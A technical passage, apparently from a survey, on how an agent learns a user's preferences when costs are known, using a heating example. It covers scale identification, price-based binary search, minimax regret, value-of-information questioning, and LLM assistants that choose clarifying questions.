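Some kinds of answer can't determine the scale, no matter how many the user gives. Skalse and colleagues prove this for error-free comparisons of trajectories and for error-free choices between gambles, such as a guaranteed hour at 20 degrees against a coin toss between 18 and 22. Choices between gambles can show how much the step from 18 to 20 degrees matters relative to the step from 20 to 22, but not what either step is worth in dollars.

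The agent can learn more from inconsistent answers if it knows β, the user's consistency, though Skalse and colleagues caution that the user's errors must also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If β is really 5 per dollar, the agent chooses the right temperature as long as it assumes a value between 4 and about 8.3. With a lower value it heats the house to 22, and with a higher one it leaves it at 18.

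The agent can avoid the guess by asking a question that includes money. Suppose it has learned from gambles that the step from 18 to 20 degrees is worth 1.25 times the step from 20 to 22. It then asks one relative value query, and the user says that an hour at 22 is worth $0.90 more than an hour at 18, so the first step is worth $0.50 and the second $0.40. The answer doesn't have to be precise, because any answer between $0.54 and $1.12 would have led the agent to choose 20 degrees at today's price.

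Asking about a large difference makes the scale less sensitive to error. An error of $0.10 changes the scale by 11% when the question is about 18 and 22, and by 25% when it is about 20 and 22. This advantage is smaller under Perrault and Boutilier's model of user error, which predicts larger errors for states that are further apart.

If the user would rather choose than name an amount, the agent can attach prices to the options and find both β and the value from her choices at two prices. Suppose she picks 22 over 20 in 88% of comparisons when both are free, and in 73% when 22 costs $0.20 more. The log odds are about 2 and 1. The extra $0.20 lowered them by 1, so β is 5 per dollar, and the step from 20 to 22 is worth 2 / 5, or $0.40.

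### Searching for a value by changing the price

If the user answers without error, the agent can find a value by binary search. It starts from a range that contains the value, asks about the price in the middle, and discards half the range after each answer. For example, if it knows that the step from 20 to 22 is worth between 0 and 1.60 dollars an hour, it first asks about a price of 0.80 dollars an hour.

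| Extra cost of 22 over 20 | User's choice | Remaining range for the step |
|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 20 | 0 to 0.80 |
| $0.40 | 22 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| $0.60 | 20 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| $0.50 | 20 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| $0.45 | 20 | 0.40 to 0.45 |

Five questions narrow a range of $1.60 to one of $0.05. The user is indifferent at $0.40, so she could have picked 20 there, and the search would then have ended between $0.35 and $0.40. For today's decision, the question at $0.50 would have been enough, and the other four matter only if the price changes.

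Amin and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies this search to all states at once. They let the agent design the tasks in which it watches the human, who always behaves optimally. One reference state has a value of zero, and the other states have values between −1 and 1. From each of the others, the human can either stay forever or move to the reference state and remain there. If she stays in s, u(s) plus the known reward for s is at least zero, and if she leaves, the sum is at most zero. The agent then changes the known rewards and halves the range of possible values for every state.

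After n demonstrations the error is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. Seven demonstrations give an error below 0.01 regardless of the number of states. The human's work still grows with the number of states, because each demonstration includes a separate decision for every state.

A single wrong answer makes binary search permanently discard the true value. Wrong answers are most likely near the end, when the price is close to that value. For a user with a β of 5 per dollar, the chance that the five-question search ends with a range containing $0.40 is only about 23%. A practical agent should repeat its questions, or update a probability distribution that never gives any possible value zero probability.

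Amin and colleagues' agent also needs an environment in which every state can last forever, and a heating agent can't change the house to provide one. They prove a weaker result for a fixed environment in which the agent can still choose the known rewards. How accurately it learns the user's preferences then depends on how much the occupancy vectors of the available policies vary in every direction. For instance, if one thermostat controls both the bedroom and the living room, the agent can't learn the value of a warm bedroom separately from that of a warm living room at any price. It doesn't need to distinguish the two values unless someone installs a second thermostat.

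The agent can also learn by varying the dynamics instead of the costs. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study an agent that chooses environments from a fixed list and asks an expert for demonstrations in each. The agent first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would add the most information. After n rounds, the largest loss in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The guarantee assumes that the agent knows how consistent the expert is, and a wrong assumption adds an error that more demonstrations won't remove. Since a heating agent can't control the weather, it would have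 to vary the dynamics by choosing which evenings to ask on.

### When the answers already include the cost

An agent that mistakes advantages for comfort values subtracts the heating costs twice. The same happens if the user subtracts the cost before she answers because she is thinking of the bill. She then reports the net rewards of 0, 0.20 and 0.10. The agent subtracts the costs again, gets 0, −0.10 and −0.70, and leaves the house at 18.

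This double counting has the same effect as a wrong scale. If the user's answers already include a share m of the cost, the agent maximises u − (1 + m)c. Dividing by 1 + m doesn't change which policy is best, so the agent acts as if it had multiplied her preferences by k = 1 / (1 + m). Full double counting (m = 1) is equivalent to k = 0.5. In the heating example, the agent chooses 18 once the user's answers include more than two thirds of the cost. Leaving costs out altogether is the opposite mistake and is equivalent to an infinite k.

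The agent can test for double counting by asking the same question at two electricity prices. The extra comfort of an hour at 22 rather than 20 shouldn't depend on the price. If the user says $0.40 when the extra heating costs $0.50 and again when it costs $0.30, she is reporting comfort alone. If she says −$0.10 and then $0.10, she is subtracting the whole cost. If her answers fall in between, the agent can use them to estimate m and correct for it. The two heating costs must differ by more than the usual error in her answers.

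### States that cost too much to matter

Known costs also save questions. Suppose heating to 24 degrees costs $1.90 an hour, and the agent is sure that no temperature is worth more than $1.60 an hour above 18. Then 24 degrees has a net reward of at most −$0.30 and can't beat leaving the heating off, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. In general, the agent can drop a policy π if it can find another policy π′ for which

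C(π) − C(π′) > max over plausible u of u · (η(π) − η(π′))

The left side is the extra cost of π, and the right side is the most that its extra comfort could be worth.

Good policies may pass through a state that is too expensive to stay in. The state's value then matters in proportion to the discounted time policies spend there. If no policy worth considering spends more than 1% of its discounted time in the state, an error of $1 an hour in the state's value changes the comparison between two policies by at most $0.01 an hour. A few rough answers from the user are enough for such a state.

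The agent has to repeat these checks when costs change. At half the price, 24 degrees would cost $0.95 and could be worth up to $0.65 an hour after costs, so the agent would have reason to ask about it. The limit on plausible values can also be set too low. A resident with a medical condition might value 24 degrees at $3 an hour, but an agent that has ruled out that temperature will never ask about it and so won't discover the mistake.

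### Choosing when the scale stays uncertain

Sometimes the agent has to act before it knows the scale. Skalse and colleagues' framework gives a yes-or-no test of whether the data are good enough, which is whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much is at stake when they don't. They call the rewards that fit the feedback the feasible set, and define a loss L(u, x) for taking decision x when the true reward is u. The agent then chooses the decision whose worst loss is smallest:

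x* = argmin over x of ( max over feasible u of L(u, x) )

The remaining worst-case loss is called the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that decision. When the decision is which policy to choose, this is the minimax regret rule that Regan and Boutilier used. Lazzati and Metelli's version also covers other uses of a reward, such as predicting how strongly the user prefers one policy to another.

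Suppose the heating agent knows the proportions between the comfort values but only that k lies between 0.5 and 2.

| Temperature | Largest possible loss per hour | Value of k at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | $1.00 | 2 |
| 20 | $0.30 | 2 |
| 22 | $0.35 | 0.5 |

The agent should choose 20. If it may divide its time, spending about 58% at 20 and the rest at 22 lowers the worst-case loss to $0.175. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as true. Such a method might settle on k = 0.5 and heat to 18, which could cost the user up to $1.00 an hour. Asking the user a question about money that narrowed k to between 0.8 and 1.2 would reduce the worst-case loss to zero, since 20 is best throughout that range.

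Constrained planning, one of the uses Lazzati and Metelli list, avoids the problem of scale. The agent maximises reward subject to a limit on cost, so multiplying u by a positive number doesn't change the answer. For example, a household with a heating budget of $0.40 an hour on average would be most comfortable at 20 degrees for 80% of the time and 22 for the rest. But choosing a budget implies a scale. When comfort is weighed directly against cost, mixing 20 and 22 is optimal only at the breakpoint k = 1.25, where comfort is valued at 25% more than it is worth. At the true values, the household gains $0.18 an hour from the mix, compared with $0.20 from staying at 20.

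### Combining a specified reward with an inferred one

The known part of a reward is often a task someone wrote down, and the learned part fills in what they forgot. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer the missing part from the initial state of a robot's surroundings. If Alice has been walking around a room and a fragile vase in her way is still intact, she probably cares about it. Their algorithm searches for the reward that makes the current state most likely, taking into account the ways she could have produced it. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extend the idea to simulated robots, for which listing every possible past is impractical.

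Shah and colleagues then add the two parts:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × specified reward

If the specified reward is minus the action cost, λ plays the same role as 1/k. In the heating example, it has to lie between 0.8 and about 1.67. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for each method in small simulated worlds whose true reward they had written themselves. The designer of a heating agent has no such reward to tune against, so they have to find λ by asking the user about money.

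Their model also has no action costs, so the inferred reward includes any costs that Alice was avoiding. If the basket holds only two apples after an assumed 100 steps of collecting time, the algorithm infers that she cares little about apples, although she may have found the work tiring. An agent that inferred the value of comfort this way from a house at 18 degrees, and then subtracted the heating cost, would count that cost twice.

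Shah and colleagues also tried a second method, which uses the specified reward as a first guess at the whole reward and updates it with the evidence from the state. The two methods performed about equally well in three of their test worlds, though adding was slightly less sensitive to its settings. They question the second method because Alice gives the robot a task when she wants something to change, so the specified reward will differ predictably from the one that explains the current state. The objection is even stronger for known costs, because an agent that used −c as its first guess at u would start with the assumption that expensive temperatures are uncomfortable.

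Developers of language models face the same problem when they combine separate reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the fact that any increasing transformation of a learned reward preserves its ranking of outputs. However, transforming rewards before adding them can change which output has the highest total. If one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores 1.5 for each, the first has the higher total, but the second has the higher total if we add the square roots of the scores instead. The paper derives a transformation for Bradley-Terry rewards and applies it to each reward before adding them. The heating agent has fewer options because it must convert comfort into dollars to compare it with the bill.

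Multiplying rewards makes their scales irrelevant to the ranking. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared multiplication with addition for hand-written features such as length, repetition and relevance to the question. Multiplication did slightly better on one test (a win rate of 37.2% against 36.2%) and more clearly better on another (a score of 34.9 against 31.4). It suits features that should limit each other, such as a reward for length and a penalty for repetition. It would not suit heating, because an agent that maximised comfort divided by cost would prefer 20 degrees to 22 at every k, even above 1.25, where 22 is better.

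Adding the two rewards makes sense when they measure different things, but less so when they are conflicting estimates of the same thing. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake, so at least one way of inferring her preferences must be confidently wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods, as Bayes' rule prescribes, can then give every candidate reward a tiny probability and produce a meaningless result. The paper instead looks for a broader distribution that allows for either preference.

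Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the behaviours that the two rewards lead to. It simulates someone who follows one reward part of the time and the other for the rest, then infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards. Judged by the true reward, following any reward in this distribution does at least as well as following the worse of the two originals.

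In a simulated kitchen, one reward favoured cake and the other toast, and the best behaviour was to make dough, which both need, and then stop. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the reward for cake between 0.01 and 0.7 and kept the reward for toast at 1. MIRD and a variant of it were the methods least likely to favour toast just because its reward was larger, though they sometimes did nothing.

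MIRD is unsuitable for weighing comfort against cost because it ignores scale. Comfort alone leads to 22 degrees and cost alone to 18. If the model treats each temperature as a separate feature, MIRD can only produce mixtures of 18 and 22. These earn at most $0.10 an hour, while 20 degrees earns $0.20.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate a trade-off with money using a flight booking. Alice can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. She has asked for the shortest flight, which the assistant reads as valuing an hour at $9, but her past bookings suggest about $0.11. Adding the rewards inferred from her request and her bookings with equal weights values an hour at $1 and selects the five-hour flight, which ignores the uncertainty about her preference. They would have the assistant treat all four flights as possible and check with Alice before it books. The best flight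 changes at $0.25, $1.33 and $3 an hour, so asking her whether an hour is worth more than $1.33 would eliminate two of the four.

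## Deciding when to act and when to ask

Alice's travel assistant can wait for her answer before booking a flight, but a heating agent has to choose a temperature every hour. The heating agent needs a rule for acting on the preferences it has learned so far, and a way to decide whether a question is worth interrupting the user.

### Acting without another question

A risk-neutral agent plans with the expected value of u. Suppose it knows the ratios between the comfort values but not their scale k, and assigns equal probability to k being 0.5, 1 or 2. The table shows the net reward in dollars per hour.

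| Temperature | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.283 |
| 22 | −0.35 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The agent should heat to 20, which earns $0.283 an hour on average. It can compute the last column in one step by planning with the average k, about 1.17. Perrault and Boutilier note that this shortcut still works when the values of different states are correlated, so that learning about one changes the agent's beliefs about another.

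Minimax regret does not use the probabilities. It selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, or worst-case loss. Here it also selects 20 degrees, where the user can lose at most $0.30 an hour.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose records from similar households make the agent 95% sure that k is 0.5, with the other 5% split evenly between 1 and 2. Heating to 20 would then lose the user 2.5 cents an hour on average, so an agent that plans with expected values leaves the heating off. An agent that uses minimax regret still heats to 20, because the feasible values of k haven't changed. Heating loses her that 2.5 cents on average if the records are a good guide, but gains her 70 cents an hour if they are misleading and k is really 2.

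The main argument for minimax regret is that if the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever feasible u is the true one. Regan and Boutilier also prefer it to the more common maximin rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value. Maximin would leave the house at 18 degrees because heating to 20 loses 5 cents an hour if k is 0.5, even though the user would miss out on a dollar an hour if k were 2.

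However, minimax regret depends heavily on which extreme cases the designer allows. If k could be as high as 3, however unlikely, the maximum regret of 20 degrees rises to $0.70 and the rule switches to 22 degrees. Such a remote possibility would hardly change a plan based on expected values.

Most of the extra computation for minimax regret goes into finding the worst case. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm finds the best policy against a short list of valuations, then searches for the valuation and rival policy that give it the largest regret. It adds these to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so exact answers are feasible only for small problems. An approximation that lets these variables take fractional values kept the average error well under 10% and took less than three seconds for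 a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, which is far smaller than a heating problem with millions of states.

### Using regret to choose questions

Regan and Boutilier also used minimax regret to decide what to ask. They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about when the agent knows only an upper and a lower bound on each. The first picks the reward with the widest gap between its bounds. The second multiplies each gap by the occupancy of its state and action, and picks the reward with the highest score. Occupancy is how often the current policy, or the policy that could outperform it by the most, visits the state and takes the action. A $2 gap with an occupancy of 0.01 scores 0.02, and a $0.40 gap with an occupancy of 0.5 scores 0.20, so the agent asks about the reward with the smaller gap.

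The weighted rule left about 68% of the original uncertainty in place in the random MDPs. Asking about the widest gaps left only about 16%, but reduced regret more slowly. The weighted rule reached a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. It never queried most of the rewards and queried a few up to eight times.

The results were similar in the server problem. The agent asked about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, and after 200 questions both its maximum regret and its actual loss were close to zero. When the agent planned with maximin and weighted the gaps by the maximin policy's visits, it asked about 68% of the pairs and found worse policies.

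An agent that uses minimax regret can stop asking once its maximum regret is small enough. But it can't tell whether a question is likely to be worth the user's time, because the worst case may be very improbable. To weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the burden of asking, the agent needs probabilities.

### The full problem

An agent that has probabilities over the user's possible preferences and a cost for each question can choose its questions as part of planning. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treated preference elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Perrault and Boutilier extended the idea to an agent that also controls a system while it asks questions.

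In their version, u is the hidden part of the state. Heating changes the house but reveals nothing about u. A question changes neither the house nor u, but the probability of each answer depends on u. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible valuations, called its belief, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each answer. An optimal plan gives the best heating action or question for every combination of house condition and belief, given that an answer may prompt a better question later and that acting now may make a later question easier to answer.

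The number of situations such a plan has to cover grows very quickly. If the agent can ask one of ten yes-or-no questions each hour, there are 20 possible question-and-answer pairs per hour and about ten trillion possible histories after ten hours. Boutilier notes that standard solution methods do not work for the elicitation problem because its states and actions are continuous.

Even much simpler problems are too large to solve exactly. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that see a reward only if they accept a penalty for observing it. In the simplest case, the agent chooses among K options for n rounds, and each choice either gives a reward or doesn't. An exact solution must consider on the order of n²ᴷ beliefs, which is about 10¹⁸ for three options and 1,000 rounds.

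### The value of one question

The usual approximation is to pretend that the next question will be the last. The one-step value of information of a question q is

VOI(q) = E[ V*(belief after the answer) ] − V*(current belief)

where V* is the value of the best policy for a given belief if the agent never asks again, and the expectation is over the answers the user might give. The agent asks if the value of information exceeds the cost of the question.

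In the heating example, an agent that knew k would choose 18, 20 or 22 degrees and earn $0, $0.20 or $1.00 an hour. The average is $0.40, compared with $0.283 without asking, so knowing k is worth about $0.117 an hour. If answering a question that reveals k takes $2 worth of the user's effort, the benefit exceeds the effort within 18 hours. The answer is worth $84 over a thirty-day month, but only $1.40 for a guest who leaves in 12 hours, so the agent shouldn't ask the guest.

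The value of information also helps the agent choose between questions. Suppose it can ask only one of these:

| Question | Effect of the answer | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| "Is going from 20 to 22 worth $0.50 an hour to you?" | "Yes" means k = 2, so heat to 22; after "no", stay at 20 | $0.100 |
| "Is going from 18 to 20 worth $0.30 an hour to you?" | "No" means k = 0.5, so leave the heating off; after "yes", heat to 22 | $0.083 |

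Each question singles out one of three equally likely possibilities, so both reduce the agent's uncertainty by 0.92 bits. An agent that chose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty would have no reason to prefer either. The question about 22 degrees is more useful because it detects the case in which staying at 20 would be worst for the user.

Some uncertainty isn't worth removing because it can't change the agent's choice. For example, the agent would choose the same temperature wherever k lies between 0.8 and 1.2. An accurate answer can't have negative value, since the agent could ignore it. This assumes that asking doesn't change what the user wants.

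In a realistic problem, the agent has to estimate the value of information by simulation. Perrault and Boutilier's agent draws ten answers the user might plausibly give. For each, it updates its Gaussian process as if the user had given that answer, solves the planning problem again and records the value of the best policy. Its estimate is the average of these values minus the value of the current best policy. To save time, the agent looks only 50 hours ahead and scales the result up to the length of the run. Perrault and Boutilier acknowledge that this tends to overestimate the value, because an answer is most useful before the weather changes.

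### When one question isn't enough

An agent that uses one-step value of information can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent gives k = 1 a 90% chance and k = 2 a 10% chance. It can ask whether going from 20 to 22 degrees is worth $0.50 an hour, but the user answers correctly only 70% of the time. A "yes" would raise the probability that k is 2 to about 21%, and the agent should switch to 22 degrees only above 25%. No single answer would change the temperature the agent chooses, so the question's one-step value is zero and the agent never asks it.

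Two "yes" answers with independent errors would raise the probability to about 38%, enough for the agent to switch. Asking twice is worth about two thirds of a cent an hour, or $4.75 over a month. If each question costs the user $0.35 of effort, the agent should ask, but an agent following a one-step rule won't.

Krueger and colleagues describe the same problem. One more observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so a one-step rule stops asking too early. They propose estimating m, the number of observations it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best one. The agent keeps paying for observations as long as

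c · m < α · (expected loss from committing now)

where c is the cost of one observation and α is a constant that the designer sets. In their tests on simple choice problems, this rule never quite beat the best of the alternatives, but it was more reliable across different costs.

In these simple problems, the best strategy is to request any observations at the start and then stop for good. An agent that delays an observation learns nothing by waiting and has less time to use the result. This doesn't carry over to heating, because summer brings conditions the agent has never asked about, and the user can answer questions about heat more easily once she feels it.

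Krueger and colleagues also point out that an agent with known dynamics can skip questions about states it can't avoid. If every policy spends the same discounted time in a state, the state's value adds the same amount to every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. One of their test environments is a corridor that forks at the far end, where only the last two states are worth asking about. Methods that estimated the value of information state by state did better there than methods that treated all states alike, but did worse in a plain chain of states because they asked for too many observations.

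A one-step rule can also fail because the agent isn't yet in a position to ask. This is the difficulty in Perrault and Boutilier's extreme case, in which the agent must pay y to enter a special state before it can ask which of roughly n states is worth x per step. The value of entering, asking and then moving to the valuable state for good is

x/n − γy + γ²x / (1 − γ)

With the earlier figures of n = 10,000, x = 100 and γ = 0.9, entering the special state would be worthwhile at any cost up to about 900. If γ were 0.5, the limit would be about 100, because the agent would discount the steps after the answer more heavily. But an agent that considers only the questions available in its current state would find none and stay where it is.

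Perrault and Boutilier say their heating method would perform poorly on a problem like this. They consider heating much easier, because the agent has little reason to stop heating sensibly just so it can ask a better question. They leave open how often the harder kind of problem occurs in practice.

### A thousand hours of simulated heating

Perrault and Boutilier tested one-step value of information on their simulated heating problem, using real weather records for 1,000 consecutive hours. Each simulated user preferred an indoor temperature between 18 and 22 degrees, which moved up to 40% of the way towards the outdoor temperature. Comfort followed a bell curve centred on this preferred temperature, and the curve's height and width varied from user to user.

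Every hour, the agent planned the next 24 hours and considered asking one relative value query. The query compared a state its best action might lead to with a state its second-best action might lead to. This kept the questions relevant to the current decision and close to conditions the user was experiencing. The errors in the user's answers and the effort of answering followed Perrault and Boutilier's model of question difficulty.

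They compared seven strategies. Five of them learned from answers, using either a Gaussian process or a random forest. The rewards are averages in dollars, after subtracting the cost of the questions.

| Strategy | Total reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the user's preferences from the start | 1,248 | 124.6 |
| Gaussian process, asks only when the value exceeds the cost | 892 | 64.6 |
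| Gaussian process, asks every hour for the first 200 hours | 861 | 55.0 |
| Random forest, asks every hour for the first 200 hours | 821 | 55.7 |
| Gaussian process, always asks | 664 | 48.0 |
| Random forest, always asks | 640 | 50.4 |
| Never heats, cools or asks | 514 | 57.3 |

The selective agent asked about 180 questions, which cost the user $58 of effort. The Gaussian-process agent that always asked did so every hour, which cost her $348. The average question cost nearly the same for both ($0.32 and $0.35), so the selective agent saved money by asking less often, not by asking easier questions. Excluding question costs, net comfort was about $950 for the selective agent and $1,012 for the one that always asked. The 820 extra questions improved the heating by about $61 but cost $290.

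The selective agent asked most often at the start, with 44 questions in the first 100 hours and 121 in the first 500. Asking this often can be worthwhile because the simulated users discount the future by only 1% an hour, which makes a lasting improvement worth about 100 times its hourly amount. A question that costs $0.35 therefore pays for itself if it improves the heating by about a third of a cent an hour. Real householders might not tolerate 44 questions in just over four days, even if the formula for their effort justifies them.

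Without discounting, the selective agent achieved about half of the possible improvement over doing nothing. With discounting, it achieved only 11%, and the other four learning agents did worse than doing nothing. At a discount rate of 1% an hour, a dollar of comfort three days from now is worth less than 50 cents today, so most of the benefit of learning comes too late to matter much. Few households are likely to be that impatient about heating, so the undiscounted results are more realistic.

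A second experiment gave stronger evidence for calculating the value of every question. Perrault and Boutilier simulated 500 hours of winter, 500 of summer, and then the same 500 winter hours again. When summer arrived, the value of the learned policies fell by about 17% because the agents knew little about the user's preferences in hot weather. The agents with a fixed allowance, now 250 questions, had used it up in winter and did badly in summer. The selective agent responded by asking more often. It didn't do so when winter returned, because it still had a good model of the user's winter preferences. It asked about 133 questions in the first winter, 71 in the summer and 50 in the second winter.

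The experiment favours the selective agent in one respect, because the agent knows how much effort each question requires of the user. In a real house, somebody would have to find that out.

### Learning how much questions bother the user

How much a user minds being asked can itself be one of the unknown preferences. *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces* (Atrash and Pineau, 2009) studies a robotic wheelchair that takes spoken commands such as "move forward one meter". Speech recognition is unreliable, so the wheelchair has to choose between acting on its best guess and asking the user to repeat or clarify the command. The paper models this as a POMDP with known dynamics, in which the user's current intention is hidden and the rewards, which represent her preferences, have to be learned.

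They treated the value of a correct action and the cost of a wrong one as known. The wheelchair had to learn the costs of three kinds of question: a general request to repeat the command, a relevant request for clarification and an irrelevant one. It learned them by asking an operator to name the best action for the current situation. If the operator said "ask her to repeat that", the wheelchair could infer that the question was worth its cost at that level of uncertainty.

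The wheelchair kept 20 candidate reward functions and solved the POMDP for each. Whenever a candidate's policy agreed with the operator, the wheelchair shifted its beliefs towards that candidate's rewards. Every 1,000 steps it replaced the three least likely candidates with new ones. Solving a few sampled problems also approximates the full problem, and it doesn't rely on looking only one question ahead.

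Atrash and Pineau recorded 263 spoken phrases from seven people carrying out wheelchair tasks with 25 possible actions. Over 50,000 steps, in which these phrases were reused many times, the learned policies came to agree more often with the operator's. But agreement stayed below 16% of actions, which they attributed to the small amount of data. The operator was a program that knew the true rewards, and the wheelchair consulted it at every step. The study therefore shows that an agent can begin to learn the cost of questions from advice about actions, but not that it can decide when to seek that advice.

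### Assistants that choose their own questions

Assistants built on language models face the same decision whenever a request leaves something out. Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, built a test in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. A language model plays each of the 16 users, and five or six preferences apply to a typical task. These are the results for users whom the assistants had not met in training:

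| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, may ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

To train the assistant, Patel and colleagues compared its actions with those of a model that knew the user's preferences. Where the actions differed, the training added a question if asking it would have made the better-informed model's action noticeably more likely. This measures how useful a question is, but the training included no penalty for asking. They found that the assistant asked four or five more questions than it needed to.

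*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies one-step value of information to the same test without training. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists and weights several hypotheses about what the user wants. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how well the assistant could do after each answer. The assistant asks only if the expected result, minus the cost of the exchange, is better than the result of acting now.

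REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when the model had examples of other users, and asked about a fifth as many questions as the trained assistant. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5%, nearly as many as the assistant that asked before every action, while asking one eleventh as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so REVOIR probably stopped asking because it predicted that further answers would change little, rather than to save the user effort.

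Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested the case where the user can correct the assistant afterwards, using ambiguous factual questions. The value of acting now then includes what the assistant would learn from a correction. REVOIR therefore asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they tested. The same reasoning applies to a resident who can easily adjust the thermostat. An hour at 20 degrees costs her $0.117 on average compared with the best setting, so a two-dollar question isn't worth asking if she would correct a wrong temperature within the hour.

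More reasoning didn't produce the same behaviour on its own. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer before choosing whether to ask or answer, it asked very few questions at the higher settings. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the request as it had interpreted it.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. A common alternative is to ask until the model is confident enough, but the right level of confidence depends on what is at stake. Correctly naming an animal was worth 1 point and correctly diagnosing a disease 10, while questions cost the same in both tasks. The value-of-information agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a confidence rule would have stopped. It matched or beat the best alternative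 in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives separately for each combination.

The agent did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and disease task, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 points per question. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. An agent with accurate beliefs shouldn't lose points on average by following this rule, since it asks only when it expects to gain. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, which may be why.

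Some assistants choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores each question by how much the agent would learn about the user's goal, and has the agent ask when asking should also improve its use of tools. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared methods on ambiguous questions using GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on uncertainty gave about as many correct answers as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

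Reducing uncertainty is a more natural aim when the number of questions is fixed. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) let an assistant ask a new user five questions to learn how they like problems explained. Each user cared about only two to four features, such as humour or formal definitions. Their method, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, a user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. CAPE uses these patterns as a prior, updates it after each answer, and predicts the preferences it never asked about.

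Bose and colleagues scored each method on a scale from 0, for a generic response, to 100, for a response based on the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8 over four sets of problems, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. A method that used the average preferences of other users and asked nothing scored about 75.5, so a good prior accounted for most of CAPE's success, and its five questions added about five points. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random mattered even less, saving about one question per user. CAPE always asks all five because it ignores the burden of answering them. A user who would give up more than about one point to avoid each question would be better off, on average, if CAPE asked none.

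## Counting suboptimal decisions when the user rates the states visited

Suppose the user rates each state without effort, but only while she is in it. The heating agent no longer has to decide whether a question is worth her effort. However, it can learn how much she values 22 degrees only by heating the house to 22, which may be the wrong temperature. It has to make some wrong decisions to learn her preferences, so it matters how many it makes.

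### Steps, episodes and regret

A suboptimal step, or mistake, is a step at which the agent's value is more than a tolerance ε below the optimal value. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, write this as V*(s) − V^π(s) > ε, where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from the current state s, and V^π(s) is the value of what the agent will do from there, including any changes in its behavior as it learns.

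Many tasks restart at regular intervals, and for these it is simpler to count suboptimal episodes. Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, count the episodes in which the agent earns over ε less than the maximum possible from the same starting state.

Regret measures the total reward lost rather than the number of suboptimal decisions. *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* (Ortner) defines the regret after T steps as T times the best achievable average reward, minus the total reward the agent collected.

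The measures can rank two agents differently. Of the two heating agents below, one keeps the house at 22 degrees forever. The other leaves it at 18 for ten hours and then keeps it at 20, the best temperature.

| Measure over 1,000 hours | Always 22 | Ten hours at 18, then 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal one-hour episodes, ε = $0.05 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Suboptimal one-hour episodes, ε = $0.15 | 0 | 10 |
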